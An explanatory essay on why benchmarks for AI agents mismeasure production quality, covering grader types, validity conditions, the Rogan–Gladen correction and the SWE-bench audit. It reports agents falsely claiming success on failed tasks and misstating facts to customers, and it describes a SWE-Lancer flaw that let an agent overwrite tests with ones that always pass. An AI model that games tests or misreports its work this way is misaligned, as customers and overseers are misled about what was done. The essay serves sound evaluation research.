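# The limits of benchmarks for AI agents, and whether a perfect evaluation system is possible

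## What an agent benchmark measures and what production quality means

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and update business records. Developers and researchers compare agents mainly with benchmarks, which are published, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, for example, an agent fixes reported bugs in open-source software and a test suite checks the fixes. In WebArena the agent operates websites, and in τ-bench it serves customers of an online shop or an airline. The usual result is a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed.

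A business that deploys an agent wants to know how well it will serve actual customers, month after month. Predicting this broader performance from a pass rate takes several inferences, and each one can be wrong.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot receives and returns text, but an agent can also change things outside the conversation. *Agent Evaluation*, by the newsletter author cameronrwolfe, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. The model requests a tool based on the situation, such as a database query or a payment function. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. This repeats until the model finishes or hands over to a person, so an early mistake can spoil every step after it.

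Suppose a customer wants a refund from an online shop for a water bottle that cost $54.04. The agent has to identify the customer, find the order, check the shop's refund policy, call the refund tool with the right order and amount, and report back. The bottle and its price come from an example retail task in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024).

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, supplies most of the vocabulary for testing such an agent. The refund request, with its starting conditions and criteria for success, is a *task*. One attempt at it is a *trial*, and testers usually run several because a model's output varies from run to run. The *transcript* is the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. The *outcome* is the state the agent left behind, here the contents of the shop's billing database. A *grader* is the code,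 model or person that determines whether the trial succeeded.

The *agent harness* is the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, instructions and a loop to act in. The *evaluation harness* is separate software that runs the tasks, records the trials, grades them and adds up the scores. A score always measures a model and an agent harness together, as cameronrwolfe stresses, so a poor result may reflect a weak model, a badly designed agent harness, or both. An *evaluation system* is everything a team uses to judge its agent, including test suites, graders, monitoring, experiments on users and human review, so a benchmark is at most one part of it.

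### The message and the database

If an agent ends a conversation with "refund processed", that message is evidence of what the customer now believes, but only weak evidence that any money moved. Banerjee's *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents* describes a case in which the customer leaves satisfied and the conversation looks perfect, but the invoice is still open because the agent never called the refund tool. This can happen without anyone introducing a bug, because the model's output during the run determines whether a tool is called. Two runs with identical code and prompts can therefore end differently, one with a refund and the other with only a message about one.

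Agents claim success on failed tasks often enough to matter. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded trials from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Among failed trials, 45% in the airline domain and 48% in the retail domain ended with a claim of success. Because most trials succeeded, these false claims occurred in roughly one in ten of all trials in each domain. In a telecom domain, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, only 3% of failed trials ended this way. Independent checking may explain the difference, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because there was only one such domain, with 15 cases.

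Many agent benchmarks grade the final state because it shows whether the task was done, as a billing database shows whether a refund was made. In τ-bench, a trial's reward is *r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>. The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one correct result, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the string "54.04". A trial passes only if both factors are 1.

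Yao and colleagues point out that their reward may be necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent could breach the policy by issuing the return without first getting the customer's confirmation. The database would still be correct, and only the transcript would show the order of events.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule to grade 507 business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. Each task has several checks on the final state and on side effects, and 30 tasks also have checks on the agent's last message. Every check scores 0 or 1, and the grade is the product of these scores, so a single failed check fails the trial. For a refund, the checks cover the state of the order, the refund entry, and whether the agent altered any unrelated customer or item.

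### Code, model and human graders

Suppose the database shows a $54.04 refund to the right card, but the agent never verified the customer's identity. A program that compares databases would mark the trial as passed. A language model given the shop's policy and the transcript might fail the trial for the missing identity check, or might overlook it. An experienced support manager would probably catch it, and might also object that the customer had to ask three times. If the agent had issued no refund, the program would fail the trial, but a model or person who read only the conversation could easily pass it.

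Grading with code is fast, cheap and reproducible, and engineers can see why an agent passed or failed. But somebody has to define success in advance, and a valid solution they did not foresee will fail. Yao and colleagues dealt with this by writing each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one final database state. This makes the grading unambiguous, but it excludes the many real complaints that a refund, a replacement or store credit would settle equally well. Code is also poorly suited to judging whether an explanation was clear or a tone appropriate.

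Model graders can assess those things, and at a scale no human team could match. They cost more than code, their verdicts vary between runs, and they need regular comparison with human judgements. They can also accept false claims of success. Advani asked five models to tell true successes from false ones in customer-service transcripts. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language made the judges rate the agent as more likely to have finished. A simple statistical classifier of word patterns, trained on labelled examples, reached about 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks.

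In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) report a better result. They gave GPT-5 the policy, the correct answer and the whole transcript, and asked it to identify particular kinds of violation. When they checked 150 of the reported errors by hand, 134 were genuine. This is compatible with the other study's result, because a judge can be right about most of the violations it reports and still miss many others. The manual check measured only how many of the reported violations were genuine. The judges in the other study were also mostly older models, so its ceiling of 0.65 should not be read as a permanent limit.

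Teams still calibrate other graders against human experts, who are slow and expensive and disagree with one another. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied 2,611 scored interviews conducted by a deployed interviewing agent. Two reviewers who evaluated the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, which was more than the agent's improvement of 0.53 standard deviations between March and August 2026. That improvement emerged only after adjustment for differences between reviewers, because a change of reviewers had made the raw scores look flat.

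In practice, teams mix the three. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build deployed agents. Of the 31 who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks. Anthropic's guide describes a refund task that combines several automatic graders. One checks the database for the refund, others check that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100 and took no more than ten turns, and a model grades empathy and clarity.

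### The components of production quality

Production quality is how well an agent serves real users over time. It includes correctness, consistency, safety, cost, speed and fit with the surrounding work.

| Component | In the refund case | What a pass rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The right amount reaches the right customer, who gets accurate information | Most of this, if the grader checks both state and messages |
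| Consistency | The same request gets the same treatment tomorrow, or in different words | An average only |
| Safety | The agent follows policy and leaves other accounts alone; any failure does limited harm | Only the rules the grader checks, with every failure counted alike |
| Cost | Model fees, plus staff time spent checking and correcting | Nothing |
| Speed | The customer gets an answer before giving up | Nothing, unless the task has a time limit |
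| Fit | Difficult cases reach a colleague with usable notes | Usually nothing |

These omissions can change which of two agents looks better. Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench and then counted a success only if the agent had also followed policy, reported policy and data truthfully, done what it said it did, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. In the retail domain, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, which put Mistral behind Kimi instead of ahead of it. The stricter rule disqualifies a trial for a misstatement about policy as well as for an unauthorised refund, so the lower figures should not be taken as rates of serious harm. The original pass rates did not show these failures, or that GPT-5 needed about two minutes per retail task while the others needed half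 a minute.

An average pass rate also leaves out consistency, because it does not show how the failures are spread. An agent with a 90% pass rate may handle nine kinds of request perfectly and always fail the tenth, so the shop can send that kind to its staff. Or it may fail one time in ten at random, so nobody knows which refunds to check. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this objection to mean success rates in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Repeated trials help expose the problem. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single trials, but its rate of passing all 20 trials of a task was 47.5%.

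Failures also differ in their consequences. If the refund tool is down and the agent says so, the customer is unhappy but the shop's records are accurate. If the agent refunds the wrong order and reports success, the shop may not notice the error for weeks. Both trials score zero, so *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate older business software, separates failures that leave the system in an acceptable state from those that do not. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare but severe harm. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation they found in customer-service tasks.

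How much each component matters depends on the job, so no single weighting would suit every agent. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of the deployed agents in their survey could take minutes or longer to respond, but 5 of the 20 teams they interviewed needed answers in real time. An agent that is too slow to be useful on the telephone may still be excellent at preparing insurance paperwork overnight.

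### From a score to a decision

Suppose the shop's agent passes 80% of its refund tests and a manager concludes that it can take over refunds. The conclusion rests on three inferences.

- *The grader passed the trial, so the agent did the task.* This requires outcome validity: a trial receives a pass if and only if the agent in fact did the task. A grader that trusts the message "refund processed" lacks it.
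- *The agent did the task, so it has the ability.* This requires task validity: an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability that the task is meant to test. A refund test that an agent can pass without consulting the policy lacks it.
- *The agent has the ability, so it will perform as well in use.* This requires external validity, the degree to which a result on the test holds in the setting where the agent will work.

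Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) formulated the conditions of outcome validity and task validity in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The words "if and only if" matter in both conditions because a test can fail good work as well as pass bad work. The conditions are harder to meet when testing agents than with multiple-choice questions, because the tester has to build a working environment with tools and then grade whatever the agent produces there, which may be a message, a file or a changed database.

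Improving one link does not improve the others. Even with a flawless database check, the shop could learn little about its real customers, who may be vague, angry or mistaken in ways that the simulated ones are not. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which uses τ-bench as its testbed, argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones. This is a problem of external validity, so better grading would not fix it.

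How strong the chain must be depends on how the score will be used. It can be weakest when the score is used only to compare two models, because a faulty grader that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. The models still need the same tasks and a comparable agent harness, and the errors must not favour one of them, as they did when τ-bench placed Mistral above Kimi. The tasks should also match the work the model will do. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score in the tests by Li and colleagues, but GPT-5.4 beat it on travel and hotel bookings by 68% to 50%.

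An agent can outperform its rivals and still not be good enough to release. The decision to release it also depends on how high it scores, how it fails, and whether a person will check its work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum thresholds for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial phase. They also observe that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Many teams make this decision without a benchmark. In 75% of the case studies by Pan and colleagues, teams worked without one and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions of the agent.

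Forecasting is the most demanding use of benchmark scores. Predicting from today's scores how agents will perform next year, or in a different business, requires assuming that the relation between score and performance will hold for untested agents and conditions. Some evidence counts against this assumption. Across 15 models released over 24 months, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Two benchmarks are too few to establish a general law, but a forecaster who assumed that reliability would rise with accuracy would have overestimated the improvement.

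## When the task or the grader is wrong

A score can be wrong before anyone interprets it, because the task is broken or the grader misjudges the result. Zhu and colleagues' two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, rule out these errors when both are met. Each is an "if and only if" condition that can fail in either direction, so there are four kinds of error.

| Error | Condition broken | Score is | Example |
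|---|---|---|---|
| An agent without the ability can do the task | Task validity | Too high | Silence counts as a correct refusal |
| An agent with the ability cannot do the task | Task validity | Too low | The task needs a website that has closed |
| The agent passes without having done the task | Outcome validity | Too high | The tests miss a bug in the agent's program |
| The agent does the task and fails | Outcome validity | Too low | The grader wants 96.124991 and rejects 96.12 |

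### Passes for work that nobody did

Some simulated customers in τ-bench ask for things that the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the rule applies and refuse. Because a refusal doesn't change the database, the grader passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged, whatever it writes to the customer. Such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns an empty response to every customer gets exactly those scores. On the airline tasks it beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Another trivial agent, which printed the whole database, reached 40% and 9.6%, because a few more tasks require only that a short string such as "4" appear in the messages.

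Repeated trials would not have exposed the fault, since an empty response passes these tasks every time. Capable agents may well refuse these customers for the right reasons, so the result does not mean that they earn 38% of the airline marks by luck. But a pass on such a task does not show whether the agent refused correctly or crashed at the start.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, had a worse flaw. Its tests sat in a password-protected ZIP archive on a file system that the agent could read and write. Without the password, the agent couldn't read the tests, but it could list the archive's contents and overwrite them. It could therefore replace every test with one that always passes, such as `assert 1 == 1`, and score 100% without fixing anything. Zhu and colleagues showed only that this was possible, not how often agents look for such flaws on their own.

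A grader can accept faulty work even when the agent hasn't cheated. In KernelBench, agents write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and the grader compares each kernel's output with a trusted implementation's on random inputs. The input generator varied the numbers but never the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory, so kernels that would fail on other shapes still passed. In some tasks, even the numbers didn't affect the correct output. One task is to compute the mean of a softmax, a function whose outputs always sum to one, so the answer depends only on how many numbers go in.

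Zhu and colleagues took three generated kernels for each of the benchmark's first-level tasks, had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws and write extra tests, and verified those tests by hand. They then ran the tests on a large published collection of kernels and found that the original grading had overstated the share of correct kernels by about 31 percentage points. Incomplete tests in SWE-bench also accepted incorrect repairs.

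Faults do not always fit neatly under one of the two conditions. Zhu and colleagues describe τ-bench's problem with empty responses as a failure of task validity but list the violated checks under outcome validity. The direction and size of the error matter more to anyone using the score than which condition it falls under.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into a checklist for people who build or use benchmarks. They started with 78 benchmarks, most of which had appeared in announcements by eight large AI developers between January 2024 and March 2025. They classified 25 as agentic and studied 17 closely. They combined what they learned with published reports of faults, advice from neighbouring fields such as software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks.

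The checklist has three parts:

- **Task validity** has ten checks on the tools, the environment and the implementation. Developers should, for example, clear all leftover data between trials, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and supply an automatic solver that proves each task possible.
- **Outcome validity** has different checks for different grading methods. A grader that searches for a phrase must cope with "not" in front of it. A model judge needs evidence of its accuracy. A comparison of final states must allow every state that a successful agent could leave, and must also cover the things an agent should have left alone.
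- **Reporting** has thirteen checks, including whether the developers estimate the effect of known flaws and publish results for human experts and for a trivial agent. It is there because some flaws are unavoidable, and a reader can allow for an error of known size.

Zhu and colleagues then scored ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each check passed. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Nine reported no result for a trivial agent, although running one takes almost no resources and would have exposed τ-bench's problem immediately.

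The figure of seven out of ten applies only to these ten benchmarks, which were popular ones chosen to cover every kind of grading. Their developers may have repaired them since. The points are also unweighted, so a fault that shifts scores by one percentage point counts as much as one that shifts them by forty.

Better evidence for the checklist's usefulness comes from CVE-Bench, a benchmark built by a team that included Zhu, in which agents attack web applications with known vulnerabilities. In one type of attack, the attacker works out the contents of a database by inserting a SLEEP command that runs only if a guess is right, then watching for a delay in the response. The grader searched the database log for a SLEEP command, which appears there whether or not it ran. This flaw had overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

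In another attack, the agent had to trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed consistently in trial runs, which made the developers suspicious. The agents were on the same network as the server, so they could contact it directly without tricking the application. Success rates fell by 10% after the developers blocked that route. This is only one benchmark, and the people who applied the checklist also wrote it. Still, experienced developers missed both faults until they checked their own work item by item.

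### Good work recorded as failure

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on it. About a week later the same model scored 95%, and the benchmark's developers declared it solved. Anthropic's guide attributes the increase to fixing grading bugs and a restrictive agent harness, without saying how much each contributed. The developers separate the two effects in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Replacing their standard harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the harness. Claude Code did not help every model, however. On the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the older Opus 4.1 has 51% with the standard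 harness and 42% with Claude Code.

The grading faults were subtle. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval around their results. When all three runs gave the same number, the interval shrank to a single point, and a difference in the last decimals counted as a failure. Other tasks were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on reasonable readings. The developers regraded eight tasks by hand in the agent's favour and removed a ninth, which needed a dataset from a dead link. Their recheck concentrated on failures, so it could have missed mistakes in the agent's favour.

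The CORE-Bench episode is a single case, but a larger audit found trials wrongly scored as failures in several benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 public trials from five benchmarks in which an agent operating websites or desktop software was recorded as failing. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, labelled every trial from its screenshots, actions and reasoning. Two groups of people independently labelled 104 of the trials, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or its cause.

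The audit confirmed 122 of the 150 failures and left 5 undecided. In 16 trials the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result, and in 7 the task was broken. Grading errors and broken tasks therefore accounted for 23 of the failures, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%).

The errors had different causes in different benchmarks. In WebArena, the grader rejected correct answers in 5 of 23 failures. AssistantBench, which sends agents to the live web, also had 5 invalid failures out of 23, all from broken tasks in which agents ran into dead search engines or tests meant to block bots. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena's grader checks records in a business database, and the audit found no errors among its 24 failures. That is encouraging for grading by database records, but samples of about two dozen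 are too small to rank the benchmarks.

Websites change after a benchmark's release, so this kind of error grows with time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 OSWorld tasks set in the Chrome browser had stopped working properly, which lowered the score of a leading open-source agent on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

The audit's own verdicts are uncertain. Of the 104 trials that everyone labelled, which included all the disputed ones, individual raters judged between 7.7% and 20.2% to be wrong failures. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude 6 instead of 10. An audit that relied on text logs would therefore probably have made the benchmarks look more reliable.

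Newer test collections have similar defects. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), a manual check of 20 environments found one with a wrong expected answer and five more with an ambiguous required format. Some graders required exact spacing or an order of fields that were not in the instructions. Yet the testing software caused only 3.1% of 940 recorded failures, so a collection can contain many flawed tasks and still produce few false failures.

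Some errors show up only when someone reruns the grader. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, using saved outputs from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. The rerun changed some recorded failures to passes and some recorded passes to failures, including some that scored zero.

Anthropic's guide recommends two easy precautions. Developers should write a reference solution for each task and confirm that it passes, which shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one right answer. They should also be suspicious when a strong model fails all 100 trials of a task, because the task is usually broken. Neither precaution would have caught most of CORE-Bench's faults, since a reference solution tests the grader on only one of the possible right answers.

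### The arithmetic of grader error

Two numbers describe a grader's mistakes. Its *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of true successes that it passes. Its *specificity*, *c*, is the share of true failures that it fails. If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the observed pass rate is

*q* = *s*·*p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*).

The first term is the successes that pass, and the second is the failures that pass by mistake. Suppose an agent truly succeeds in half of 1,000 trials, and the grader has *s* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8. The grader passes 450 of the 500 successes and 100 of the 500 failures, so the reported score is 55% instead of 50%.

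Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

In the example this is (0.55 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to model graders, but the algebra is the same when the grader is a program or a person.

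A grader's errors can raise some agents' scores and lower others'. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct solutions (*s* = 0.9) and rejects 80% of incorrect ones (*c* = 0.8). The errors cancel for an agent whose true success rate is two thirds. Weaker agents score too high, with an agent that never succeeds scoring 20%, and stronger agents score too low, so the benchmark understates the differences between agents.

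The formula also helps explain why CORE-Bench's faults stayed hidden. Wrong failures lower an agent's score by (1 − *s*)·*p*, which grows with the agent's true success rate. If the grader never passed a true failure, Opus 4.5's drop from 95% to 78% implies a sensitivity of about 0.82. The same sensitivity would lower the score of an agent with a true rate of 20% by only about four points, and the best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new. The developers add that stronger agents also find correct methods that the grader's writers didn't anticipate. Either way, a grader may become inadequate as agents improve.

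To use the correction, a team needs to estimate *s* and *c* by having people label a sample of trials and comparing their labels with the grader's. Both estimates carry error, and dividing by *s* + *c* − 1 magnifies it. When that quantity is 0.7, an error of one point in *q* moves the corrected score by 1.4 points. For a poor grader with *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5, the quantity is 0.1 and the same error moves the corrected score by ten points. With the original grader, the correction even turns an observed score of 15% into a success rate of −7%. A negative rate is a sign of a bad estimate of *c* or too few trials, and repairing the grader then makes more sense than correcting its scores.

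The audit by Dong and colleagues gives the share of recorded failures that were really successes. This is easily confused with the error rate in the formula, 1 − *s*, which is the share of real successes recorded as failures. The two can differ widely, even if the audit's 10.7% applies to an agent's recorded failures and all its passes are genuine. If the agent passed 60 of 100 trials, about 4 of its 40 failures were successes, and the grader's sensitivity is 93%. If it passed only 20, between 8 and 9 of its 80 failures were successes, and the sensitivity is 70%. The audit sampled no passes, so it gives no estimate of *c* and cannot show whether the five benchmarks understate or overstate performance overall.

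BIRD, a benchmark in which agents translate questions into database queries, shows how much this can matter. In a sample of 500 of its reference queries, 11.65% were wrong. Zhu and colleagues use BIRD as an example of good reporting and correct its leaderboard by assuming that 11.65% of recorded passes and 11.65% of recorded failures are wrong. This lowers the top score from 74.9% to about 69%. If the grader instead misjudges 11.65% of true successes and 11.65% of true failures, the Rogan–Gladen formula raises the same score to about 82%. Faulty reference queries probably fail correct answers more often than they pass wrong ones, which would favour an upward correction, but confirming this would require relabelling a sample of actual trials.

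A formula of this kind can't repair a broken task. If a website has closed, the agent did fail to finish, and the grader correctly records a failure. The developers have to fix or remove the task.

### How grader errors change a ranking

If the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on two agents, the observed gap between them is (*s* + *c* − 1) times the true gap. The gap shrinks, but the agents stay in the correct order as long as *s* + *c* is greater than 1.

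A grader can rank two agents in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose agent A succeeds in 60% of trials and agent B in 55%, and the grader catches 90% of failures for both. The grader passes 95% of B's successes because B words its answers the way the grader's author expected. It passes only 80% of A's successes, which are just as correct but often in another format. A therefore scores 52% and B about 57%.

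- A's observed score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 52%.
- B's observed score is 0.95 × 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 57%.

The worse agent wins by five points. More trials would not help, because they would only measure the wrong gap more precisely.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that several of its tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic's guide, this penalised models that followed the instruction, including Claude, and favoured models that ignored it. The extreme case is an agent that gave empty responses on τ-bench. It helped no users but outscored a working agent, because the grader's specificity for this kind of failure was only 62%, meaning it wrongly passed the other 38%.

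A grader's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on which agent it is grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a team can reuse one set of human labels for several models only if it assumes that the judge errs equally on all of them. A team that calibrated its grader on last year's agent makes this assumption whenever it uses that calibration to correct a new agent's score. Labelling a few dozen of the new agent's trials is a reasonable check, especially when the two agents' scores are close.

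### Grading the outcome or the procedure

The arithmetic depends on knowing whether each trial succeeded, and people sometimes disagree about that. In one τ²-bench task, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight. The airline does not allow flight changes on such tickets, so the benchmark's designers expected the agent to refuse. But the policy allowed passengers to change cabin, and it allowed flight changes in the higher cabins. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. The grader recorded a failure, though Anthropic's guide calls the agent's solution better for the user.

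Anthropic's launch announcement called this solution "insightful (and legitimate)" (quoted in the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card*, 2025). But its system card, the technical report on the model, described it as a loophole (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*). The behaviour disappeared once the policy stated that its purpose was to prevent every path to a modification.

The agent did nothing that the written policy forbade, so by that policy the grader was wrong. But the airline presumably meant the policy to exclude what the agent gave the customer from the cheap ticket. The grader enforced this intended policy, while the agent had seen only the written one. Anthropic's own test of a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and this task does not meet it. The more basic fault was in the instructions, though the case is often useful as a warning against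 rigid graders.

The τ-bench study by Cao and colleagues provides the strongest evidence for looking beyond the outcome. Its stricter rule accepts a success only if the agent's conduct also passes six checks. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes failed at least one check, with GPT-5 at the low end in both domains and Mistral-Large-3 at the high end. The researchers read all 131 airline successes that their GPT-5 judge had flagged and agreed with its verdict on 124.

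Some of these agents' failures were less a breach of the required procedure than a bad result that the grader did not check. Two of the six checks concern the customer's wishes and questions, and others concern whether the agent told the truth. In one trial, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her account and saw a regular membership, but then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as Gold. In another, an agent changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. Both trials passed because the database was right.

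Other violations really are about procedure. After the system rejected the certificate the customer had chosen, the agent that misstated the flight time also sent the refund to a gift card without asking. How serious that is depends on the customer and the amount, but no final state can show whether a customer consented.

A violation rate also depends heavily on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 trials in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had earned a perfect score on τ²-bench and found that 83% broke at least one procedural rule. That looks worse than most of the results from Cao and colleagues, but in the wider set of 140 trials, 449 of the 723 violations were for messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which the instructions prohibited but few customers would notice. Sediqin and colleagues report that only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four of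 their checks, one of which required the result to stay stable over five runs. None of these figures is a general rate of bad work among runs that score well.

Outcome checks can also be too strict, as Cao and colleagues found in another airline task. A customer with a family emergency asked to cancel her ticket, then to change it, then to add insurance. The agent refused all three requests because the policy ruled them out. It then offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed, and she accepted. The simulator ended the conversation in the same message as her acceptance, so the agent never made the booking, and it received full marks. If it had made the booking, it would have scored zero because the database would have changed. Zhu and colleagues had credited τ-bench with listing every acceptable final state, so even a careful review with a checklist can overlook a legitimate outcome.

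Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. This is a good reason not to require particular tool calls in a particular order, but a shop can still check that its agent verified a customer's identity, as Anthropic's own example of a refund test does. Dong and colleagues propose a rule that fits both cases, which is that the grader should test exactly what the task statement declares. The grader should look for consent before a payment if the policy requires it, and ignore the order of two database searches if the policy doesn't specify one. Whoever writes the policy still has the hard job of deciding what to require, as the flight upgrade shows.

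Each extra check can wrongly fail a clean trial. If six checks each wrongly flag 2% of clean trials, independently of one another, together they fail about 11% of clean trials, since 0.98<sup>6</sup> is roughly 0.89. A stricter grader therefore catches more bad work but also rejects more good work, so a team that adds checks has to measure sensitivity and specificity again. The team should also distinguish minor breaches from serious ones, which the rule used by Cao and colleagues does not do.

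## Leaked answers, faulty tests and saturation: the case of SWE-bench

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create and that developers routinely cited when releasing new coding models. It had found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions and that models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

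A faulty test passes incorrect work or fails correct work. *Contamination* means that test tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. A contaminated model can pass by recalling the answer, even if the test is sound. *Saturation* occurs when scores are so close to the highest attainable that they no longer separate agents. Even a good benchmark saturates once agents have mastered its tasks.

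In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. Scores that bunch together well below the ceiling are a sign of stagnation, which better models may overcome. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index is 1 when there is no gap and about 0.02 when the gap is twice its standard error. By this measure, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated. Benchmarks with private test data were no less saturated than public ones, which suggests that leaks are not the main cause, although only four of the 60 were private.

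The index takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't show why scores have stopped rising. On SWE-bench the reason was hard to work out because faulty tests and contamination interacted. Faulty tests lower the highest score an agent can reach without having seen the solutions. Contamination can lift a model past that limit, because a model that has memorized the original solution may also have memorized details that the tests require but the task description omits.

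### From a resolved issue to a task

SWE-bench uses the public records of software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature in an *issue*, and a programmer proposes a change to the code in a *pull request*. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and required at least one test to go from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

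The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. The evaluation harness then runs the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, along with tests that passed both before and after. The trial succeeds only if all of these tests pass.

This method takes little work because programmers have already written the problem, a solution and the tests. But they wrote the tests to check that particular solution, and the issue wasn't meant to be a full specification. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the scikit-learn project, where a user reports that the software ignores a certain setting. The test passes only if the software issues a deprecation warning with particular wording, which the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion that the agent can't see.

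To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the problems, with three reviewers for each. They rated how badly the issue was underspecified and how readily the tests would reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI excluded a problem if any reviewer gave it a score of 2 or more, or if it had another major fault. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI excluded 68.3% in all. From the roughly 540 that remained, it selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

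GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks may explain part of the increase, but scores also rose when comparing tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks.

OpenAI warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. Jimenez and colleagues had proposed addressing this by continually adding issues more recent than a model's training data. But the set of issues in SWE-bench Verified did not change, and half of them date from 2020 or earlier.

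### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

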